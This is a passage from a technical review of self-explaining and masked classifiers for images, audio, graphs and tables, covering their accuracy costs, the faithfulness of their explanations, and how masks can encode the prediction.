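The table compares P2P with the grid and with COMET, an earlier method whose masks dim pixels instead of removing them. The last column shows results after Vandenhirtz and Vogt inverted COMET's masks, so that the classifier received the supposedly unimportant pixels at full strength and the important ones dimmed. All figures are averages over ten seeds. COCO-10 and ImageNet-9 are photograph datasets with ten and nine classes.

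| Dataset and share kept | Full image | Even grid | P2P | COMET | COMET inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 95.79% | 94.56% | 94.45% | 94.35% | 95.07% |
| COCO-10, 40% | 89.36% | 86.79% | 89.53% | 88.43% | 87.98% |
| ImageNet, 50% | 71.22% | 70.66% | 68.70% | 70.90% | 69.70% |
| ImageNet-9, 30% | 94.45% | 93.89% | 94.42% | 94.12% | 94.27% |

COMET was almost as accurate with its masks inverted, so its accuracy hardly depended on which pixels the mask highlighted. When Vandenhirtz and Vogt kept only the top 40% of pixels on COCO-10, COMET's classifier made its original prediction just 60% of the time, because it still relied heavily on the dimmed pixels.

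P2P's masks removed pixels completely and matched the objects better. On COCO-10, 47.0% of the area P2P kept was on the labelled object, compared with 36.4% for COMET and 25.5% for random selection. P2P matched the accuracy of the full-image classifier on COCO-10 and ImageNet-9 but was 2.5 points lower on ImageNet, a difference far too large to be due to the choice of seeds.

SANM's masks are also soft, but Formby and colleagues don't report accuracy with the masks inverted or rounded to 0 and 1, so it is unclear how much information their classifier gets from partly hidden regions.

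### Training towards radiologists' marks

None of these studies varied the weight of the mask term over a range. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, did so for a related kind of loss on chest X-rays. Their masks come from annotation, not from a selector: radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormalities. The classifier always receives the whole image, and training pulls its Grad-CAM heatmap towards the boxes. (ALIGN, by Hong and colleagues, pulls the heatmap towards a learned mask instead.)

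The total loss is the cross-entropy plus α times an explanation loss. The explanation loss measures the share of the heatmap's most active half that falls outside the boxes, and it applies only to images that show the disease. Faruqui and Dubey tried seven forms of the loss, which differ in the score used to produce the heatmap. One form uses the difference between the raw scores of the two classes, and another uses the square of that difference. For each form, they trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of seven diseases, with 1,000 to 3,000 positive examples per disease, at α = 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. This gave 49 test accuracies for each value of α.

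As α rose, the median accuracy stayed about the same, the mean fell slightly and the results became more spread out, so the average loss was not shared equally across runs. For example, if 42 of the 49 runs stayed at 85% and seven fell to 78%, the median would still be 85% but the mean would fall to 84%. A similar fall in the mean could also come from a smaller group of runs with larger losses, or the reverse. Even if all 24 runs below the median got worse, the median would not change.

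Faruqui and Dubey suggest that some diseases are more sensitive to the explanation loss. The form of the loss could also be responsible, since each disease and each form accounts for exactly seven of the 49 runs. The form based on the squared difference in probabilities had lower and more variable accuracy than the others, so avoiding it might remove part of the problem. Either way, someone building a classifier for one disease needs to know how the loss affects accuracy for that disease over several seeds, which a stable median doesn't show.

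The effect on the explanations was also mixed. With a larger α, more of the heatmap's total activity fell inside the boxes, but the heatmaps missed more boxes entirely. The share of the most active half of pixels that fell inside the boxes also dropped. This is unexpected because the explanation loss is one minus that share, so giving the loss more weight should have raised the share. As published, the loss also depends only on whether each pixel is in the most active half, so it provides no gradient for training. The code presumably used graded values, so the loss it minimised may have differed slightly from the published one.

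*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), a later study of X-rays that can show several diseases at once, uses each disease's annotations to guide its heatmap. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased the heatmaps' alignment with the annotated regions by 0.343 to 0.499 in four networks. Because the training directly rewards this overlap, the gains are in plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Sparse evidence instead of a sparse input

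A penalty can also act on the evidence for each class, which needs neither a selector nor annotations. Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, do this for medical images. An ordinary convolutional network averages its last feature maps over the whole image and then computes the class scores. SoftCAM reverses the order. It computes a score for every class at each location and then averages the scores, so each class has an evidence map whose average is exactly its final score. If $A_c^{ij}$ is the evidence for class c at location (i, j), the loss with the sparsity penalty is

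$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i,j,c} \left|A_c^{ij}\right|$$

The table gives accuracy for the original network, SoftCAM without a penalty, and the sparse version. The tasks are to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, deposits called drusen in cross-sectional retinal scans, and pneumonia in chest X-rays.

| Network and task | Original | SoftCAM | Sparse SoftCAM |
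|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, retinal photographs | 90.7% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| VGG-16, retinal scans | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| VGG-16, chest X-rays | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-50, retinal photographs | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-50, retinal scans | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 95.3% | 94.2% | 94.1% |

The penalty changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.2 points. On the retinal scans, which have 500 test images, those two changes amount to three images and one. Even ResNet-50's drop on the chest X-rays without a penalty, from 95.3% to 94.2%, is probably due to chance. ResNet-50 has a single linear layer after the averaging step, and averaging before or after a linear layer gives the same result. Without the penalty, the two ResNet versions can therefore compute the same functions, so the 1.1-point gap between them comes from variation between training runs.

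The losses are also small partly because Djoumessi and Berens chose the highest λ₁ that did not noticeably harm accuracy on validation data. The table shows that a penalty can be nearly harmless, but it doesn't show how much accuracy falls at a given level of sparsity. On the retinal photographs, the chosen λ₁ was 50 times larger for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16.

The penalty helped more on some tasks than others. Djoumessi and Berens divided each image into patches and measured what share of the 15 patches with the strongest evidence overlapped lesions marked by clinicians. With the penalty, ResNet-50's share rose from 46% to 86% on the retinal scans, from 40% to 52% on the retinal photographs and from 74% to 78% on the X-rays. On the scans, removing the top patches also reduced the model's confidence much more with the penalty than without it, but this measure of faithfulness barely changed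 on the photographs.

SoftCAM's evidence maps show exactly how the class score adds up over locations, but unlike an input mask, they don't hide any of the image from the network. As with late masking, pixels at a location with zero evidence may still have influenced the evidence elsewhere. SoftCAM therefore has no masked accuracy, and its small accuracy losses can't be compared with SANM's 8.43-point loss, which comes from a classifier that couldn't see part of the image.

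*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an input mask by learning binary masks for the feature maps at several depths of a network. With the best of four settings, accuracy rose from 89.2% to 90.7% on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and from 96.2% to 97.3% on Hard-ImageNet, whose photographs contain strong misleading cues. These results show that a learned mask does not always lower accuracy, but some of the gain may have come from a pathway AIM adds to combine features from several depths, which the baseline lacks. A fairer baseline would include that pathway with every mask fully open. On Hard-ImageNet, the most accurate setting also had a smaller share of its heatmap on the object than the baseline did, 33.2% compared with 36.6%.

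### Image resolution, dataset size and diffuse evidence

Formby and colleagues note that the drop in accuracy was largest on CIFAR-100, which has the smallest images, and on the brain MRI dataset, which has the fewest images. They suggest that the drop may shrink as images and datasets get larger.

Their own results support this only weakly. CIFAR-100 is the only dataset with small images, so the resolution pattern depends on one case, and CIFAR-100 also has far more classes than the medical sets. Among the four datasets with equal image sizes, the largest and the smallest had almost the same loss in masked accuracy, 2.20 points for ImageNet-1k and 2.14 for brain MRI. The selection rate may also have differed between datasets, and the black backgrounds made the medical masks easier to satisfy.

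Other systems show the opposite pattern. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) describes a single network that outputs both a class and a set of pixels meant to be enough for that prediction. Training alters the other pixels and penalises any change in the predicted class. The table compares how much accuracy three systems lose on CIFAR and ImageNet.

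| System | Accuracy measured | Loss on CIFAR, points | Loss on ImageNet, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANM | Masked | 8.43 (CIFAR-100) | 2.20 |
| P2P | Masked | 1.34 (CIFAR-10) | 2.52 |
| Bassan and colleagues' system | Unmasked | 1.96 (CIFAR-10) | 4.7 |

Two of the three systems lost more accuracy on ImageNet, which has larger images and a much larger training set. P2P also lost no accuracy on COCO-10, which has only 10,000 training images. However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of image size or training set size. P2P enlarged the CIFAR images to 224 pixels, started from pretrained networks and kept 50% of each ImageNet image but only 20% of each CIFAR image. Bassan and colleagues selected 13% of the pixels on CIFAR-10 but less than 0.5% on ImageNet.

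Accuracy also depends on how a system alters the unselected pixels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues' system gained 0.36 points of accuracy when it replaced those pixels with random values and lost 1.26 points when it replaced them with zeros. Changing only the replacement values made a difference of 1.6 points, about as large as many of the differences between datasets.

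SANM's smaller accuracy loss on large images could also be a side effect of its noise, because the same mask may hide less of a large image. At a mask value of 0.2, a pixel is 20% image and 80% noise, so the noise is four times as strong as the picture. But an area that fills one pixel of an image 32 pixels wide fills a block of 7 × 7 pixels at a width of 224. If the underlying image is nearly uniform across that block, averaging the pixels cuts the noise to a seventh, from 0.8 to about 0.11, which is weaker than the 0.2 that remains of the picture. A convolutional network can easily learn such averaging.

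A proper test would shrink ImageNet images to several resolutions and train on subsets of several sizes, with nearly binary masks and a fixed selection rate. Until someone runs this test, there is no good reason to expect an eight-point loss just because the dataset or its images are small, and a large dataset doesn't rule one out.

There is even less evidence on diffuse features. Formby and colleagues acknowledge that their mask terms suit distinct objects better than textures or patterns spread across an image. A smooth, sparse mask tends to cover one compact region, so when relevant features appear throughout the image, the mask must either leave some of them out or grow. None of their five datasets isolates this problem.

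Djoumessi and Berens ran the closest test, comparing two penalties on images of pneumonia, which can cover a large part of the lung. The lasso penalty, used in sparse SoftCAM, sums the absolute values of the evidence and pushes many of them to zero. The ridge penalty grows with the square of each value and leaves small values in place. The table shows results for ResNet-50, measured against the boxes that mark the disease. Higher values are better.

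| Version | Share of evidence inside the boxes | Strength of evidence across the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.526 | 0.251 |
| Lasso | 0.654 | 0.182 |
| Ridge | 0.440 | 0.316 |

Accuracy was about 95% with either penalty. With the lasso, more of the evidence fell inside the boxes than with the ridge, but more of the diseased area had little or no evidence. VGG-16 showed the same pattern. When a disease fills much of the lung, a sparsity penalty can therefore produce a map that misses diseased tissue without lowering accuracy.

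## What audio, graph and tabular experiments show

On audio, one interpretable design lost 12 points of accuracy on a small dataset and very little on two larger ones. On graphs and tables, accuracy rose in some experiments and fell in others. Some of these designs remove parts of the input, while others keep all of it but restrict how the model can use it.

### A classifier built on a dictionary of sounds

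Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, trained a classifier whose explanations are sounds that a person can play. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a spectrogram X as a product of two matrices:

$$X \approx WH$$

Each column of W is a frequency pattern, such as the hum of an engine, and the matching row of H gives that pattern's strength at each moment. No entry is negative, so the patterns can't cancel each other when added.

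The designers learn W first and then fix it. A convolutional network processes the recording, and a second network converts the outputs of its last three blocks into H. The system averages each row of H over time, with learned weights, and a linear layer computes the class scores from the results. Write f(x) for the convolutional network's own prediction and g(x) for the prediction from H, which is the one users get. Joint training minimises

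$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f_y(x) - \gamma \sum_c f_c(x)\log g_c(x) + \alpha \lVert X - WH \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert H \rVert_1$$

The four terms train the convolutional network to classify, make g agree with f, tie H to the actual sound, and keep H sparse. To explain a prediction, the system picks the patterns that contributed most to the class score and computes their share of the spectrogram at each point. This share is a soft mask, and applying it to the recording produces the sound played as the explanation. The classifier always receives the whole recording, so the system has no masked accuracy. Any accuracy it loses comes from predicting through H.

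| Dataset and measure | Ordinary network | Joint training | Interpreter trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50, 50 kinds of everyday sound, accuracy | 82.5% | 70.1% | 65.4% |
| SONYC-UST, New York street noise, area under the precision-recall curve | 0.601 | 0.581 | 0.567 |
| OpenMIC, 20 musical instruments, F1 | 0.831 | 0.825 | 0.825 |

Parekh and colleagues describe the jointly trained system as generally comparable with the ordinary network. This description fits the last two datasets but not ESC-50, where the error rate rose from 17.5% to 29.9%.

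ESC-50 has only 2,000 recordings, so each training run had 32 per class. Its dictionary also had only two patterns per class, compared with ten for street noise and 15 for instruments. Dictionary size is the less likely cause, because the losses levelled off when Parekh and colleagues tried larger dictionaries.

The ESC-50 comparison isn't quite fair either, because ordinary training changed only the network's final layers, while joint training also adjusted the pretrained convolutional layers, which may have caused overfitting. But the interpreter in the last column used the ordinary network unchanged, and its accuracy was even lower, so much of the loss probably comes from predicting through H.

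The weight on the reconstruction term, α, matters as much as λ does for a mask. With the interpreter trained afterwards on street noise, raising α from 1 to 10 cut the reconstruction error from 0.045 to 0.028 and lowered agreement with the classifier only from 0.921 to 0.900. Raising α to 100 cut the error only slightly further, to 0.027, but lowered agreement to 0.612.

Parekh and colleagues did not measure faithfulness for the jointly trained system, reasoning that its predictions come from the interpreter itself. The contributions do add up to the class score, but H comes from late layers, so a pattern's activation may depend on sounds outside the part the user hears, as with late masks on images. For the interpreter trained afterwards, removing the selected patterns from ESC-50 recordings lowered the probability of the predicted class by a median of 0.113, while removing the same number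 of other patterns at random lowered it by less than 0.0001.

Recent reviews suggest that explainable AI is still less developed for audio than for vision, according to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026). Other recent audio work explains classifiers that have already been trained. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) compares post hoc methods against the annotated times of sound events, and *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) fits masks to a frozen classifier.

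### Dropping edges from a graph

A graph neural network classifies a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer updates every node using its neighbours, so removing an edge stops information from passing along it. *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (2020) described a network that learns the importance of edges and features during training and is about as accurate as ordinary graph networks.

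Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, report gains in both accuracy and explanation quality. Their method, Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), handles each training graph in four steps:

1. A graph network computes a representation of every node.
2. For each edge, a small network reads the representations of its two ends and outputs a keep-probability p.
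3. The system samples which edges to keep, using Gumbel-softmax.
4. The same graph network processes the thinned graph and predicts the class.

The loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the keep-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid G_S) + \beta \sum_{\text{edges}} \left[p \log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}\right]$$

Here G_S is the thinned graph. The penalty has the same form as Paranjape and colleagues' sparse prior, but Miao and colleagues set the prior r to 0.7. An edge kept with probability p = 0.7 therefore has no penalty, while an edge that is always kept has a penalty of 0.36 nats and one that is always removed has a penalty of 1.20 nats. As a result, training leaves unimportant edges to be kept or dropped at random and raises p towards 1 for edges that the prediction needs. The explanation is the ranking of edges by p.

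GSAT therefore removes much less of the input than a sparse mask does. In a molecule with 20 bonds of which three matter, it would keep those three and each of the others with probability 0.7, for an average of 3 + 17 × 0.7 = 14.9 bonds. Any unimportant bond may or may not reach the predictor, which discourages reliance on accidental patterns.

Miao and colleagues also offer a proof that the right subgraph optimizes GSAT's objective for any β between 0 and 1. They assume that the label is an invertible function of that subgraph plus independent noise, but the proof holds only without noise. Suppose each graph contains one of two equally common patterns, and random flips leave the label matching the pattern 80% of the time. Keeping the pattern provides 0.193 nats of information about the label and 0.693 nats about the graph. The objective multiplies the second figure by β and subtracts it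 from the first, so keeping nothing scores higher when β is above 0.28. The invertibility assumption also excludes tasks where several patterns lead to the same label.

The next table shows test results for two graph networks, GIN and PNA, averaged over ten runs. In Spurious-Motif, an artificial dataset with three classes, a small pattern in each graph determines its class. In the training data, the rest of the graph also matches the class with probability b, but in the test data it is random.

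| Dataset | GIN | GIN with GSAT | PNA | PNA with GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules that inhibit HIV (area under the ROC curve) | 76.69 | 76.47 | 78.91 | 80.24 |
| Sentences as graphs | 82.73 | 82.95 | 79.87 | 80.92 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 95.74 | 96.24 | 87.20 | 93.96 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 39.87 | 52.74 | 68.15 | 68.74 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 39.04 | 49.12 | 66.35 | 64.38 |
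| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 38.57 | 44.22 | 61.40 | 57.01 |

GSAT's largest gains were on Spurious-Motif with GIN, but plain GIN was close to the 33% expected from guessing. At b = 0.9, switching from GIN to PNA raised accuracy by 22.8 points, four times the gain from adding GSAT to GIN. Adding GSAT to PNA then lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, about three standard errors. Starting from a pretrained PNA network avoided this loss and gave 61.49% accuracy.

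Miao and colleagues scored explanations by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a relevant edge ranks above an irrelevant one. GSAT with GIN scored 99.6 on a dataset of mutagenic molecules and 83.4 on digits, while the best of five other methods scored 91.0 and 73.1. On Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, it scored 72.0, about the same as the best other method's 72.3. With PNA, GSAT's AUC rose from 83.3 to 88.7 as b went from 0.5 to 0.9, while accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. A good edge ranking doesn't guarantee that the predictor ignores the misleading part of the graph.

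Randomly dropping edges mattered more than the penalty. At b = 0.9, replacing the random choices with fixed edge weights cut accuracy to 38.0% with GIN and 39.6% with PNA. Removing the penalty but keeping the randomness raised GIN's accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered its explanation score by 5.7. With PNA, removing the penalty lowered both accuracy and the explanation score.

### Later tests of graph explanations

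Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested GSAT and three similar models in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. GSAT had the highest explanation AUC on all three real molecular datasets, from 90.7 to 99.0, and classified 91.5% to 98.6% of their graphs correctly. On the mutagenic molecules, its explanations were less concise than those of SMGNN, a model that directly penalises mask size. GSAT's edge scores added up to 44% of the number of edges, compared with 20% for SMGNN.

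Tai and colleagues also fed each model its own explanation and found that it often produced a different one. Reweighting the edges changes the information that reaches each node, which changes the edge scores. The important edges mostly kept their scores, so the researchers lowered the score of any edge that changed:

$$\tilde{m} = \max\left(0,\; (1 - \eta\,\lvert m_1 - m_2 \rvert)\, m_1\right)$$

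Here m₁ and m₂ are the edge's scores on the first and second passes, and η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.4 ends at 0.48, below an edge that scores 0.7 both times. The correction raised the explanation AUC in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 3.9 points, without retraining.

Tai and colleagues also varied the weight β of SMGNN's size penalty on an artificial dataset. Accuracy stayed at 95% to 97% for small weights, then fell to about 93% at β = 0.5 and 81% at β = 1. At β = 1, even the scores of important edges became sensitive to changes around them. But the paper also cites earlier work in which choosing the weight by validation accuracy left the penalty too weak and the explanations full of irrelevant edges.

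Others have questioned whether these explanations are faithful. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, found limitations in several such models and in the measures used to test them. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, proved that under ideal conditions, losses like GSAT's favour the smallest subgraph that still gives the same label. Suppose one classifier outputs yes if a graph has any edge, and another only if every node has an edge. When both output yes, a single edge is a smallest explanation for either, so the explanation doesn't show which rule the classifier uses. If the graph has several edges, removing the one in the explanation leaves the first classifier's output unchanged, which gives the explanation a faithfulness score of zero.

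The problem is smaller when the label depends on whether a particular pattern is present. Azzolin and colleagues show that for such tasks, the smallest subgraph is enough for a positive prediction no matter which other edges are added back. Several of GSAT's explanation tests, including Spurious-Motif and the mutagenic molecules, are tasks of this kind, which makes them a favourable setting. The proof also treats edges with p = r as absent, but GSAT keeps them 70% of the time during training.

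### Selecting columns from a table

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) applies joint training to tables by selecting different columns for each row. A selector chooses the columns, a predictor classifies from those columns alone, and a third network classifies from every column in the table. The selector learns by policy gradient from the difference between the two classification losses, which makes the gradient estimates less noisy.

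On artificial data with many irrelevant columns, the INVASE paper reports better predictions with selection than without it. This is consistent with masks reducing overfitting, but the data favour a selector because they were built so that the label depends on only a few columns. Good predictions also don't show that the selected columns are the evidence for the label, since the choice of columns can itself encode the label.

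### Penalties on a survival model

*Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks to predict whether patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, will die within five years. The data cover 812 patients and include age, 16 blood measurements and one bone marrow measurement. The study regularises the networks but learns no mask, so they always receive all 18 features.

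The researchers tested two penalties, each with a weight α from 0 to 8. The first penalises disagreement with a simple logistic regression on age and lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme measured in blood. The second pulls each prediction towards the average outcome for patients at the same disease stage.

With no penalty, accuracy on the 122 test patients was 68.9%. The best penalised network reached 72.1%, or four more patients classified correctly, and the simple regression alone scored 69.7%. With so few patients, the standard error of a single accuracy near 70% is about 4 points, and 72.1% is the highest of many results on the same test set. The first penalty therefore caused no clear loss of accuracy, but there is no good evidence of a gain.

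With the second penalty, accuracy was below the unpenalised network's for most values of α. A very large α would make every prediction equal to the average for the patient's stage. Stage 2 contains 595 of the 812 patients, and 54.6% of them died within five years, so the network would predict death for every stage 2 patient. Predicting from the stage averages would be right for 492 of the 812 patients, or 60.6%. The accuracy lost with a strong penalty of this kind therefore depends mainly on how accurate the penalty's target is.

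Both penalties changed which features the network relied on, as measured by SHAP. Without a penalty, the most important feature was a blood protein called free lambda light chains, followed by age and LDH. With the first penalty, age and LDH ranked first and second at every α from 1 to 8. With the second, LDH and albumin were the top two features, and age fell from second to as low as twelfth. These shifts confirm that the penalties worked as intended, but they don't show that SHAP described the penalised networks more faithfully.

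### Making a model easier to imitate

Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, penalise a model for being hard to explain with a simple local model. Their method, ExpO, samples m points $x'_j$ around each training input, fits a linear model with coefficients β to the network's predictions there, and penalises the remaining error:

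$$R(f, x) = \min_\beta \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(f(x'_j) - \beta^\top x'_j\right)^2$$

LIME explains predictions with a similar local model, so a lower penalty should make its explanations more accurate.

The ExpO penalty removes no input, so the lost-information argument does not apply to it. A network that computes 10x₁ + 3x₂ uses both features fully and has a penalty of zero, whereas a mask penalty would increase with each feature kept. ExpO can still lower accuracy when the best predictor bends sharply within the sampled neighbourhood, because the penalty then favours a straighter, less accurate function. Where the bends only fit noise, straightening them can raise accuracy.

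ExpO significantly lowered prediction error on three of seven regression datasets and made no clear difference on the other four. The evidence for a gain in classification is weaker. Accuracy in predicting hospital deaths from 51 features was 83.0% without the ExpO penalty and 83.4% with it, a difference within the variation between runs. On handwritten digits, a version of ExpO that penalises changes in the prediction around each input left accuracy at 99%.

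The full penalty requires many extra predictions per input, so Plumb and colleagues also tested a version that needs fewer because it varies one randomly chosen feature at a time. This one-feature version lowered accuracy on the hospital data to 82.0%. For the positive class, LIME's average squared error around each input fell from 0.182 to 0.051 with the full penalty and to 0.085 with the one-feature version.

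LIME explanations were also more useful to people for the ExpO model than for the ordinary one. Participants used them to decide which features of a house to change to raise its predicted price into a target range. In results from 54 participants, they needed an average of 8.0 changes with the ExpO model and 11.5 with the ordinary one. Unlike overlap with human annotations, this task tests whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour.

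### Results side by side

| Domain | Design | Change in accuracy | Explanation measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, everyday sounds | Prediction through a dictionary of sounds | −12.4 points | Not measured for the jointly trained system |
| Audio, street noise | The same | −0.020 (precision-recall area) | Not measured for the jointly trained system |
| Audio, instruments | The same | −0.006 (F1) | Not measured for the jointly trained system |
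| Graphs, digits | GSAT with GIN | +0.5 points | AUC 83.4, best other method 73.1 |
| Graphs, Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | GSAT with GIN | +5.7 points | AUC 72.0, best other method 72.3 |
| Graphs, Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | GSAT with PNA | −4.4 points | AUC 88.7 |
| Graphs, artificial patterns | SMGNN, size penalty raised to β = 1 | About −15 points | Scores of important edges became less stable |
| Tables, artificial data | INVASE, columns selected for each row | Better with selection | Not covered here |
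| Tables, myeloma | Penalty towards a simple regression, no mask | No clear change | Age and LDH became the top two features |
| Tables, myeloma | Penalty towards stage averages, no mask | Lower at most values of α | LDH and albumin became the top two features |
| Tables, hospital deaths | ExpO, full penalty, no mask | +0.4 points | LIME error fell from 0.182 to 0.051 |
| Tables, hospital deaths | ExpO, cheaper penalty, no mask | −1.0 point | LIME error fell from 0.182 to 0.085 |

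## Checking that the mask does not encode the prediction

The selector can classify the input itself and pass its answer to the predictor through its choice of what to keep, a failure known as encoding. Masked accuracy can then be high even if the kept part does not contain the evidence for the prediction, which would make the mask worthless as an explanation.

### A code made of positions

Suppose a system sorts reviews into negative, neutral and positive. Its selector keeps only the first word of a review it classifies as negative, the second word if neutral and the third if positive. From "Superb acting throughout, a moving story and a wonderful score", it keeps "throughout". The predictor outputs "positive" because the third position is filled, and would do so even if the word there were "dreadful". Masked accuracy then equals the selector's own accuracy as a classifier of complete reviews.

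The usual loss favours this code. In the table, the penalty is λ times the share of words kept, and the probabilities are made up.

| Words kept | Probability of positive | Classification loss | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 5.05 |
| Three words of evidence | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 1.61 |
| One word, used as a code | 0.95 | 0.05 | **0.10** | **0.55** |
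| None | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The code has the lowest total loss of the four for any λ between 0 and about 10. A stronger size penalty only increases its advantage over the three words of evidence.

One quick test is to replace each kept word with the word at the same position in another review. If the predictions don't change, they don't depend on what the kept words are. This test can detect a mask that encodes the prediction in the positions of the kept words, but not one that encodes it in the choice of words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a selector that keeps a period when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. Swapping those marks would change the prediction, although neither is evidence for either label.

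### Lemma 1 and the single pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that such codes can be the best solution to the joint training objective. Their Lemma 1 has four conditions:

- the input fully determines the label;
- there are at least as many features as classes;
- the penalty grows with every feature kept;
- the filler is a value that never occurs in the data, so the predictor can tell which features are missing.

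Under these conditions, the optimal system keeps at most one feature of each input.

The proof works by counting masks. With D features, D + 1 masks keep at most one feature, which is enough to give every class its own mask. A selector that classifies perfectly can therefore encode the label in a mask that keeps at most one feature. The classification loss is then zero, so keeping a second feature would increase the penalty without reducing that loss.

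A second result covers noisy labels, where the mask must encode a probability for each class instead of a single class. A 28 × 28 digit image has 785 possible masks with at most one pixel and 307,721 with at most two, so even two pixels can encode very fine differences in probability.

Training may not reach the optimum the lemma describes, but it came close in one experiment. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, a joint method from 2018 in which the designer fixes the number of features kept, on handwritten digits. With one pixel per image, it was 96.0% accurate, compared with 97.8% for the full-input baseline. They had tuned each method by choosing the smallest mask whose accuracy was within 5% of the baseline. Although this is a sensible way to set λ, here it led them to a model whose explanations were useless. The check for encoding therefore has to come before choosing the mask size.

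### Features that only decide which others matter

A mask can also encode the prediction while keeping relevant evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in hospital patients with chest pain. An abnormal blood level of the protein troponin indicates heart injury, and heart imaging is then a good guide to the patient's risk. If the level is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative.

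A selector can keep the heart image for one troponin result and the X-ray for the other. The predictor can then infer the result from which image it receives, so keeping troponin as well would only add to the penalty. A doctor reading the explanation would see a relevant image but no sign that troponin mattered. Jethani and colleagues call inputs like troponin control flow features, and prove in Lemma 2 that the best penalised solution omits them when the label comes from a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features.

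Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. A mask encodes if, for some explanations that actually occur, knowing that the selector chose these features changes the probability of the label, even when their values are already known:

$$p(y \mid x_K = a,\ \text{mask keeps } K) \ne p(y \mid x_K = a)$$

They illustrate it with coin flips, which fit the hospital example. Suppose each picture has an equal chance of showing a problem or not, and troponin is abnormal half the time. The outcome matches the relevant picture 90% of the time and is unrelated to the other one. For a patient whose troponin is unknown, the heart image matches the outcome 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of the time. When the selector has chosen the heart image, it matches 90% of the time, and the extra 20 points come from the selector's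 choice.

A mask can encode the prediction even when the branches all use the same features. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) study switch features, which affect the label only through the range they fall in, such as temperatures above or below 20°C. The selector can drop the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can treat a missing temperature as a sign of warmth. They prove that a system can lower its training loss by omitting the feature at least as often as its most common range occurs. For a feature that is positive half the time, that means omitting it on at least 50% of inputs.

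The theorem shows only that such a solution exists, but trained systems came close to it. In three artificial datasets, the sign of one "switch" feature determined which other features mattered. INVASE kept the switch feature for about 51% of inputs, and L2X kept it for about 58%. INVASE found 83% to 90% of the relevant features, and would have found at least 99.8% if it had always kept the switch feature.

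### A flat accuracy curve as a symptom

Encoding changes how to interpret a plot of accuracy against mask size. If accuracy hardly falls as the mask shrinks, the removed features may be redundant, or the selector may be encoding more of the prediction in which features it keeps.

In the three-signal problem, a fixed mask loses accuracy as λ rises and becomes empty when λ passes 0.193. A selector can instead encode the prediction by keeping no signals when most are positive and one signal when most are negative. The predictor then only needs to check whether any signal was kept. It is 89.6% accurate, with half a signal kept on average. The total loss is 0.334 + 0.5λ, which is lower than that of an empty mask until λ reaches 0.72. Accuracy therefore stays flat well beyond the λ at which any fixed mask would be empty.

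A flat curve is therefore a good result only if it stays flat when the predictions come from a separate evaluator, which cannot have learned to decode the mask.

### Why retraining on the chosen masks misses the problem

One check is to apply the learned masks to the whole dataset and train a new classifier on the result, as ROAR ("remove and retrain") does. Retraining avoids testing a classifier on inputs unlike those it was trained on, but the new classifier could also learn the code. In the one-pixel digits, the pixel's position still indicates the class, so a new classifier could learn this as easily as the old one did.

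Retraining on what the mask removed, as ROAR does, doesn't solve the problem either. In the hospital example, suppose the mask keeps only the relevant picture. The new classifier then receives troponin and the irrelevant picture, which together don't help predict the outcome, so it is right only 50% of the time. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR gives this mask its best possible score, even though the explanation omits troponin, because removing the explanation destroys all the predictive power.

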